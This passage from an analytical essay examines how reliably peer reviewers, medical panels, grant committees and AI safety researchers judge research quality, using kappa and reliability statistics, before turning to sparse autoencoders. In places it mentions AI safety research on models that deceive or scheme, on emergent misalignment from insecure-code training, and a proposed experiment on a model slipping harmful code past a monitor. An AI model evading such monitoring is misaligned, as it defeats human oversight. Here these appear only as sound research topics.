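| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
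|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 per cent. But each rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would often have agreed by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for. Committee 1 accepted 25.9 per cent of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5 per cent. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have accepted 0.259 × 0.265, or about 7 per cent of the papers, and both rejected 0.741 × 0.735, or about 54 per cent. They would thus have agreed on 61 per cent by chance. Their actual agreement was 13 points higher, out of a possible 39, so kappa is 13/39, or 0.33. Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 fair and one between 0.41 and 0.6 moderate.

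Before the results came out, Lawrence predicted that the committees would disagree on 20 per cent of the papers, and Cortes predicted 25 per cent. The median guess in an online forecast was around 30 per cent. The actual figure, 26 per cent, was in line with these predictions. The same result surprised researchers when it was stated as each committee rejecting about half of the papers that the other accepted.

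The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers. The committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, where random choices would have produced 35 per cent. This gives a kappa of about 0.35, almost the same as in 2014. These figures count as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed about 27 per cent.

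The two committees reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. Anyone who had seen only one committee would have thought the case was clear. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the senior reviewers the other committee's comments on papers where the two committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way, in 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right.

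Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often other researchers cited the papers over the following seven years. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, but they at least reflect judgments other than the reviewers' own.

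The 2014 reviewers also judged whether each paper could have a major impact, a question much like the one workshop participants face. Their answers correlated at only 0.16 with later citations. The two committees' answers correlated at 0.27 with each other, compared with 0.55 for their overall quality scores. The impact question allowed only two answers, which lowers correlations, but these results don't support the idea that researchers find promise easier to judge than quality.

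Cortes and Lawrence don't think committees should aim for perfect agreement. If committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, because an unusual paper rejected by one could then be accepted by another. The same could apply to research agendas if several funders rely on different panels.

### Panels of doctors

Medical panels have agreed more often. In the appropriateness method, which RAND and the University of California at Los Angeles developed in the 1980s, doctors read descriptions of patients and rate an operation for each one from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweigh the risks. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the operation is inappropriate for a patient if the panel's median rating is between 1 and 3, uncertain between 4 and 6, and appropriate between 7 and 9, so long as the ratings aren't too far apart. Panellists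 don't have to reach a consensus.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the method by running three nine-member panels in parallel for each of two operations, coronary revascularisation (which restores blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). They drew the panels at random from specialist societies' nominees, so the panels were unlikely to differ systematically.

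| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the heart operation was necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Whether the heart operation was inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Whether hysterectomy was inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed slightly more often about inappropriate operations than about necessary ones, but the kappa for inappropriate operations is much lower. With 95 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.52 implies that the panels would have agreed about 90 per cent of the time by chance. That happens if each panel calls only about one case in twenty inappropriate. Panels that object so rarely will agree about most cases even if they object to different ones. Workshops tend to approve nearly everything, so a high rate of agreement between two of them would also mean very little.

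Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients. The share of operations that counted as inappropriate was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The researchers concluded that the method could help to compare populations but that doctors shouldn't use it alone to decide one patient's treatment.

Those panels had similar members by design. In *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, Hutchings and Raine (2006) examined how differences in membership affect judgments. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't, and people whose work is judged by a set of performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. The panellists' country made no consistent difference. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels that mix specialties,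 because such panels can take account of more opinions.

The conclusions of an AI safety panel probably also depend on who is on it. A panel of interpretability researchers would probably rate interpretability more highly than a panel of people who test models from the outside would, and AI company staff might be harsher than others about a safety standard their employers would have to meet.

### What a meeting adds to written scores

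Grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet, so their work is closer to a workshop's. Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found no agreement about which applications were better (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). Elizabeth Pier explains in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

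Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, caution against reading too much into such a result, because the applications were all good. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from who reviewed them. Suppose the applications' true quality and the reviewers' errors each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. Reliability is then 1²/(1² + 1²), or 0.5. If we keep only the best applications, and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, reliability falls to 0.3²/(0.3² + 1²), or 0.08, even though the reviewers' errors are the same size as before.

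This explains only part of the disagreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which had not been funded. The average of three reviewers' scores still had a reliability of only about 0.2, and the researchers estimated that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder, which is below the 0.75 usually considered "good". Reviewers' stable habits, such as always marking harshly, accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so adjusting for harsh markers would not help much. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

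In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested whether a meeting sorts out such differences, using four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers in total. In each panel, three people scored an application privately, the panel discussed it, and then everyone gave a final score. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and numerical scores.

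| Agreement (alpha) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Among members of the same panel | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Between different panels | 0.23 | −0.05 |

Panellists agreed with one another by the end of their meetings, but agreement between panels was no better than chance. One application, which Pier and colleagues called "Molloy", shows how this can happen. NIH scores run from 1 (best) to 9, and in two of the panels the three reviewers started with an average of 3.0. At the end of one panel's discussion, all three announced a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very favourable score for an application with such serious problems, another member agreed, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. The other panel's reviewers finished with an average of 3.0.

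Some of the agreement within panels comes from an NIH rule that expects other members to score within the range of the three reviewers' final scores or say openly that they have not. But the three reviewers also converged, with their alpha rising from 0.09 to 0.55. The evidence that discussion pushed the panels apart is weaker. Only 12 applications reached discussion in more than one panel, and the growth in the average gap between panels, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Still, there is no sign that discussion brought the panels together. Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels to judge the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make the scores more reliable.

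*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports much higher agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who assess applications for European Union research fellowships. But it compares the experts with one another and with the score they settled on together, not with a second panel. Australia's main medical research funder did compare two panels, which independently judged 60 applications from early-career researchers and made the same funding decision on 83 per cent of them (a kappa of about 0.6). So low agreement isn't inevitable, although nobody knows whether the panels or the kind of application explains the higher agreement.

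Another experiment used a question closer to the vague ones that workshops discuss. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, randomly assigned 119 health care researchers and practitioners to four online panels to define "continuous quality improvement". Panelists rated 11 possible features of the definition, saw their panel's answers, discussed them anonymously and rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 on a five-point scale.

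Disagreement within the panels decreased for 36 of 43 judgements, but the panels did not converge. All four gave the same verdict on seven of the 11 features before the discussion and on five afterwards, when kappa was 0.36. Two panels finished with identical lists, while another left out three of the features on those lists and added one of its own. The differences may be partly due to chance, since two of the panels had only ten people left by the end, but the groups that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower showed a similar pattern.

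### Do panels at least agree about what is bad?

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that their reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The 2021 experiment seems to support this, because the second committee agreed with 85 per cent of rejections but only 49 per cent of acceptances.

However, the committees rejected 77 per cent of all papers, so a committee that chose at random would have upheld 77 per cent of rejections and 23 per cent of acceptances. The real committees beat chance by 8 points out of a possible 23 on rejections and by 27 out of a possible 77 on acceptances, which is about 35 per cent of the possible improvement in both cases. These two fractions are always equal when two committees accept the same share of papers, so a table of acceptances and rejections can't be used to show that panels are better at spotting bad work than good work.

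The same problem affects the agreement rates in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. Yet their scores differed more for the weaker applications, partly because those covered a wider range, so reviewers could agree to reject an application while disagreeing about how weak it was.

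A better test is to see what happens when the committees become more or less selective. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked this out for 2021 from the committees' notes on which papers they would have moved up or down.

| Share of papers accepted | Disagreement between committees | Improvement on random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (highlighted papers only) | 5.8% | 8% |
| 16% | 20.3% | 25% |
| 23% (the actual decisions) | 23.0% | 35% |
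| 34% | 29.4% | 35% |

The committees were much better at separating the top third from the rest than at picking out the very best. One committee marked 29 papers for special presentation and the other marked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Organisers choose these highlights partly for their broad appeal, so the choice may depend more on taste. The citations also support this pattern, although accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations.

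A second workshop is more likely to agree with the first about which agendas fall in the better half than about which should rank highest. Unfortunately, workshops usually publish their top priorities and rarely say which agendas they would drop.

Many disagreements concern cases that the panels themselves found close. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers. This falls to 16 per cent if we leave out disagreements where the accepting committee noted that the paper could be moved down or the rejecting committee only narrowly rejected it. Workshops could similarly mark which of their priorities only just made the list.

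### How far the comparison holds

The medical panels had advantages that AI safety workshops lack. They rated specific cases, could draw on a long record of earlier patients, and had randomly selected members. Their kappas of 0.5 to 0.8 are probably about the best a workshop could achieve, and only if its questions were as precise.

Grant reviewers judge plans, as workshop participants do, but they work from written proposals, and the NIH asks them to declare conflicts of interest. At a workshop on interpretability, most of the people judging the agenda may work on it. The NeurIPS reviewers are closest to AI safety researchers in background, but they judge finished papers with results, which should be easier than judging plans. They also have to reject most papers, so they must choose between papers of similar quality, while a workshop can call ten agendas promising without ranking them.

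A second AI safety workshop might agree with the first more often than any of these panels did, because many of the same people would attend both. As with the two Singapore documents, that agreement would be weak evidence of reliability.

### Two rooms

An organiser can get a second panel without inviting more people by splitting the participants into two groups that meet and report separately. This requires little more than another room and a second chairperson.

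Participants must be assigned to the two rooms at random. If they choose their own room, friends and colleagues will sit together, and differences between the rooms will reflect this. Shekelle et al. and Khodyakov et al. sorted people into types and then drew at random from each type, which kept the panels balanced. A workshop could sort participants by employer and research agenda. Both rooms should receive the same questions and the same briefing, and participants should write down private scores before any discussion. Each room should finish its written conclusions before anyone hears from the other, so the rooms should not share coffee breaks until then.

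The organisers should also decide in advance how much agreement counts as a match. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases*, a plan for two parallel online panels, requires 70 per cent agreement and a kappa of at least 0.41, and calls this conservative because panels' results are "rarely better than moderate". *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth* has a similar plan to examine each panel's ratings separately before testing whether they match.

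That bar is too low for a short list. Suppose each room picks its top five from the same 20 agendas, and three agendas are on both lists. The rooms agree on 16 of the 20, because both chose three and neither chose 13. Agreement is 80 per cent and kappa is 0.47, which passes the bar. But two rooms that picked at random would share three or more agendas about 7 per cent of the time, and four or more only once in 200 times. Having everyone score all 20 agendas and comparing the two rooms' averages would be better, since scores contain more information than a list of favourites.

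If participants recorded private scores, an organiser who has held only one meeting can still estimate how much the result depends on who attended by drawing random subsamples of those scores. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* describes doing this with three surveys of between 175 and 553 people, counting how often a subsample's median rating matched the full group's. This method can't show how much the result depends on the conversation, which seems to be where Pier's panels diverged.

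Agreement between two panels drawn from the same guest list is only modest support for their conclusion, because everyone on the list may share the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because it means the workshop's consensus would have depended on who was assigned to which panel. Once both panels have written their reports, the organisers can bring them together and ask each to explain its choices. If one panel heard about a failed experiment that nobody in the other knew of, the panels can settle the difference that day. If they still disagree, the organisers should publish both reports.

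## Can AI safety researchers tell which research is worth doing?

None of the panels in these experiments judged AI safety research. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, published a more direct test, *TASTE*. They asked safety researchers to judge the same research proposals and counted how often the researchers preferred the same ones. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and good experiments.

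### Ten judges and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write the proposals. They started with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which pairs of fellows spend four months on a safety project. The model turned the pitches into questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks, and then wrote new proposals in response. After several rounds of filtering, the team had 45 questions, each with three proposals of about 280 words.

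The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. The team recruited them through MATS, a mentoring programme, and Constellation, an independent research centre. Four judges looked at each set of three proposals. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers.

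This is a small version of the two-room test, because each pair of judges can be compared with another pair who scored the same proposals but did not join their conversation. Whenever a judge preferred one proposal to another, Baig and colleagues checked whether the two judges in the other pair had the same preference. Random guesses would match half the time. The table shows how often the judges agreed, with the number of preferences in brackets.

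| Judge's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Overall, the judges agreed about as often as they would by chance, both before and after discussion. They did clearly better than chance only on the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, about a fifth of the total. Agreement on these was 68 per cent, which is 18 of the possible 50 points above chance, or a kappa-style score of 0.36. The NeurIPS committees scored about the same across all their papers, including the ones they were unsure about.

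### Did the discussions help?

Baig and colleagues think that discussion helped the judges. All seven judges who held strong preferences after discussion agreed with outsiders more often on those preferences than on their solo judgements as a whole. To test whether judges could get the same benefit without talking, the team took the preferences that judges had held strongly before the discussion and averaged each judge's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57 per cent, no better than the 59 per cent for the judges' own scores. If discussion helps and averaging doesn't, the conversation itself must have added something.

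The samples are too small to show whether discussion made a difference. There were 58 strong preferences after discussion, 70 before it and 44 averaged ones. Even if discussion had no effect, gaps of 9 to 11 points between samples of this size would turn up roughly a quarter of the time. One judge also supplied 30 of the 58 preferences and agreed with outsiders on 62 per cent of them, barely more than the 59 per cent on all of that judge's solo preferences. The other six judges agreed with outsiders 75 per cent of the time, but had only 28 strong preferences between them.

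Judging by the table, discussion may have improved the judges' sense of how confident to be more than it improved their opinions. Before they talked, their strong preferences matched outsiders' views 59 per cent of the time and their other preferences 52 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 68 and 44 per cent. Someone who learns from a partner that they have misread a proposal may become less sure of their opinion without finding a better one. If that is what happened, workshop organisers should ask participants how confident they are after the discussion as well as before it, and give little weight to views that people hold only moderately.

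The recordings show what the judges disagreed about. An AI model summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One judge misread the proposal | 17% |
| One judge did not know about earlier work | 9% |
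| Both judges found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or a judge not knowing about an earlier paper. A short conversation can clear up a misreading or tell a colleague about the earlier paper. Differences in expectations and in weights account for 44 per cent, and these can remain after a good conversation. In one case, a judge liked a plan to check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave traces in its behaviour, because it was a simple first step. The other judge thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reason, and both kept their original rankings.

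### What the judges' scores measure

The judges spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal, counting 90 minutes working alone on each batch of 15 and 60 minutes discussing it. Some also rated proposals outside their speciality. Agreement might be higher if specialists had an afternoon for each proposal, although workshop participants often spend no more than ten minutes on a research agenda.

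The scale also makes the results harder to interpret. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from an AI model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced, full-time alignment researcher, so a proposal could score well by not sounding AI-generated. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was newer, and which would matter more for safety if completed. The models' answers about novelty correlated with the judges' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, and their answers about importance at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models may be bad at recognising importance, but the judges may also have been rewarding originality rather than whether the research was worth doing.

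Baig and colleagues then used the clearest judgements to build a benchmark for AI models. They kept a pair of proposals only if one judge had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance.

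The 77 per cent is how often researchers agree when one of them thinks the answer is obvious, not how often they agree about proposals in general. Each judge could compare three pairs of proposals for every question they saw, which makes 540 comparisons for the whole group, but only 19 passed the tests for confidence and score difference. Most of the benchmark consists of pairs of proposals written for different questions, which gave the team many more combinations to choose from.

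The figure also depends on how the team calculated it. Often no outside judge had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team compared scores that could come from different outsiders. On the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent, according to Baig and colleagues. Different ways of limiting the repeated proposals gave estimates between 70 and 82 per cent. One judge also supplied about 40 per cent of the benchmark's answers.

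The team also collected judgements on 24 further questions, but excluded them as lower in quality because the judges agreed much less. These questions used a different method of generating proposals and only four of the ten judges. Those differences may justify the exclusion, but low agreement alone doesn't, because agreement is what the study set out to measure.

Most importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so we cannot say whether the judges preferred the better ones. Baig and colleagues describe one outside test of their own preferences. In December 2025 they generated 40 proposals with an earlier AI system, picked the two they liked best, and entered them in the fellowship's real selection round without revealing that an AI had generated them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals prove little, but three people who knew the field had picked them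 as their favorites.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 areas

The 53-expert survey described earlier asked about whole areas of research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written notable papers in those areas, and about one in ten answered. Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, and together they produced 546 assessments, or about five for each of the 105 areas.

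An area's "promise" score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table shows the top seven areas and the number of people whose ratings went into each average.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3 people) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2. Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
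| 3. Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4. Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5. Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6. Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7. Measuring how groups of AI agents interact | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its average importance would have been 4.33, and its promise score would have fallen to 13/3 × 4.25 = 18.42, placing it sixth. Even a single 4 would have moved it down to third. The judges in TASTE often differed by this much after reading the same text.

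Areas rated by only a few people also tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking, because three people can easily all be unusually enthusiastic or unusually gloomy. Of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, eight had exactly three importance ratings, and they came 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Some of the gap between the high and low scorers is probably real, since the low scorers were mostly theoretical topics with no direct link to severe harm. But a funder who chose the top two areas would be relying on three people's importance ratings for each.

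Different people also rated different areas. Somebody who works on groups of interacting AI agents would naturally choose to rate that category, and every area in it finished in the top 30. Respondents may have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous, and they recommend that future surveys ask respondents about their own fields. Since people mostly rated areas close to their own work, it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, though O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal.

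O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas unscored because they had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. They also left out tests of whether AI can automate AI research, an ability that leading companies now consider important to track in their safety frameworks. The absence of these tests reflects who answered the survey, but a reader who sees only the ranking could take them for a low priority.

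The averages also hide disagreement. Seven people rated the importance of "feature and circuit analysis", the core of mechanistic interpretability, and their ratings had an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, for example, would produce those figures. A funder who saw only the average would conclude that experts were mildly in favour, when several may have thought the work very important and others unimportant.

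The broad results are more reliable. The sixteen people who rated the detection of hidden abilities differed little about its importance and even less about its tractability. Respondents also put practical testing and monitoring well above the theory of deep learning. O'Brien and colleagues present the survey as one piece of evidence among many and call its results "directional", which seems right. The survey is useful for learning which kinds of work these experts favoured, but not for ranking them exactly.

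### Predicting which method will work

When nobody knows the right answer, we have to rely on agreement among experts instead. For some questions, researchers learn the answer soon afterwards, and we can check whether they predicted it, provided we asked them beforehand. For example, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls this observation surprising. That surprise suggests that researchers' expectations were wrong, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have predicted a different result, or how confidently.

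In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict the results of published experiments. The researchers read summaries, without the results, of two methods that a paper had compared, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards. They then said which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The 45 pairs of methods covered five topics, including alignment, with five researchers judging each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. Answering took nine minutes on average.

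The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about as often as expected by chance. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere between about 34 and 64 per cent, so they may have had some skill, but not much.

Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, and compare this with agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. The comparison overstates how much the experts agreed, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five members of a group voted by tossing a coin, each would be in the majority 69 per cent of the time on average, only six points less than the experts. That gap is too large to be luck over 45 pairs, so the experts did share some opinions about which methods look promising, but those opinions did not lead them to the right answers.

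The experts may have favored impressive mathematics. When Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex method was worse, the complexity often misled the experts. If they acquired this taste from the same papers and conferences, that would explain how they could agree more often than chance without being more accurate than chance.

To estimate the best that humans could do, Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and these experts scored 60 per cent. This isn't evidence of skill either, because they picked the experts after marking the answers. With about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people guessing at random would get close to 70 per cent right.

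The outcomes were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model, GPT-4.1, on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons. It was right about half the time before training, and afterwards it was right on 64.4 per cent of the pairs the experts had seen and 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585. The descriptions therefore contained clues about which method would work, which a system could learn from thousands of examples with known answers. Researchers see far fewer results, mostly from papers whose methods succeeded, and this is not the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for good intuition.

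### Choosing experiments

Researchers may do better when they can run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied this in October in *TasteVal*. They divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. They tested only the last two, by giving everyone the same eight AI research problems, which included choosing a model's training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

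A person or an AI model acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code and reported the results, which kept programming ability out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and paid them to read up on the subject beforehand. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

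The study measured taste by how much computing the researcher needed. If an expert uses 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. The model's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the humans'.

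In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. Someone choosing between research agendas based on one exciting result needs the same caution as those experts.

The problems in TasteVal all came with a quick and reliable score, which someone judging a safety agenda lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems this could be chance, and the human experts did not attempt the harder version, but the drop suggests that much of what looks like good judgement depends on frequent scoring.

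Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well AI models could predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it. The models saw the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. A simple method, predicting that the next score would equal the last one, had an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. The researchers did not ask humans to make these predictions. Still, if a third of the simple method's error comes from unpredictable noise, a panel should not expect to predict the results of less well-defined research precisely.

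### One idea each against 150 attempts

Anthropic's other study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was about safety methods themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that small AI models show, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). They had teams of AI agents look for training methods that reduced each fault without making the model less capable. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

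For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out faithfully. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

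This may reflect the number of attempts rather than poor human judgement. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, against about four from humans. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of the 154 would come from the agents about 97 per cent of the time, and the agents would win on all seven faults about four times out of five. Chen and colleagues warn that their figure is biased upwards. They also don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

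The human ideas came from specialists, who had each chosen their best idea for a fault they had studied. For three of the seven faults, none of these ideas both scored above zero and left the model's general ability intact. The scoring was strict. Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks and a tenth of it on a third would score 0.29, but if it made no progress on the third, it would score zero. Some of the failed ideas may therefore have been partly useful.

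Like those 28 researchers, workshop participants usually recommend approaches before anyone has tried them on the problem in hand. The study suggests that they should expect many sensible ideas to fail at the first attempt, and that being able to try again easily matters more than picking well at the start. When Chen and colleagues gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to begin from, those teams did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. All the teams had already read the same literature, most of it presumably by humans, so the result shows only that one more suggestion from an expert added little once the agents could test their own ideas.

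None of this shows that AI agents, or anyone else, can tell which problems deserve attention. Humans chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues picked faults that existing tests could measure. They distinguish these from problems such as scalable oversight, where a wrong answer can look right to the people checking it, so researchers have no reliable score to improve through quick trial and error.

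### Trying the rejected proposals

The studies above test either whether safety researchers agree or whether predictions about experiments come true, but nobody has yet combined the two. An organiser could do so by taking pairs of TASTE proposals on which the judges had a strong preference and carrying out both. Other researchers who had not seen the scores could then read both sets of results and say which taught them more. At four months for two people, a human team could test only a few pairs, but AI agents could now do some of the work at a small fraction of the cost.

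The judges could also predict the results. One of the TASTE proposals is to test whether an AI model trying to get harmful code past a monitoring system succeeds more often if it has seen records of its earlier encounters with that system. Before the experiment, each judge could write down how much they expect the success rate to rise. The team would soon learn whose predictions were reliable, at least for experiments of this kind.

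Such predictions might also change which projects people want to fund. If every judge expects a rise of about five percentage points, they will probably learn little from the experiment. If one expects no change and another expects a rise of 50 points, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the result will show who. Almost a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE came from conflicting expectations like these. A workshop that keeps only the proposals everyone likes may therefore discard some of the experiments its members would learn most from.

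## What became of approaches that the field agreed on?

Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals, but researchers have tried several approaches that much of the field once favoured. Choosing cases with hindsight can make past agreement look foolish or wise, so this section includes a case only if there is dated, public evidence that many researchers agreed, and if a later test or reversal bears on what they agreed about. This rule excludes agendas that nobody can test within a few years, so the four cases below are a poor guide to long-range theoretical work.

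### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a very large stock. They call these patterns features and hoped that each would match one concept a person could name.

Early results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the features SAEs found were on average easier to interpret than neurons, the network's own basic units. In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that recent work had found SAEs effective at discovering interpretable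 features. An early progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. Nobody polled the field, so the evidence that it agreed on SAEs is mostly what people chose to work on.

Researchers had no list of the concepts a model uses, so they could not check an SAE's features against one. They judged an SAE largely by how closely it rebuilt the model's activations and how few features it needed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that the rebuilt activations were poor copies. A model running on these copies usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability did not realise this, perhaps because most papers reported the drop in performance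 on a scale that made it look small.

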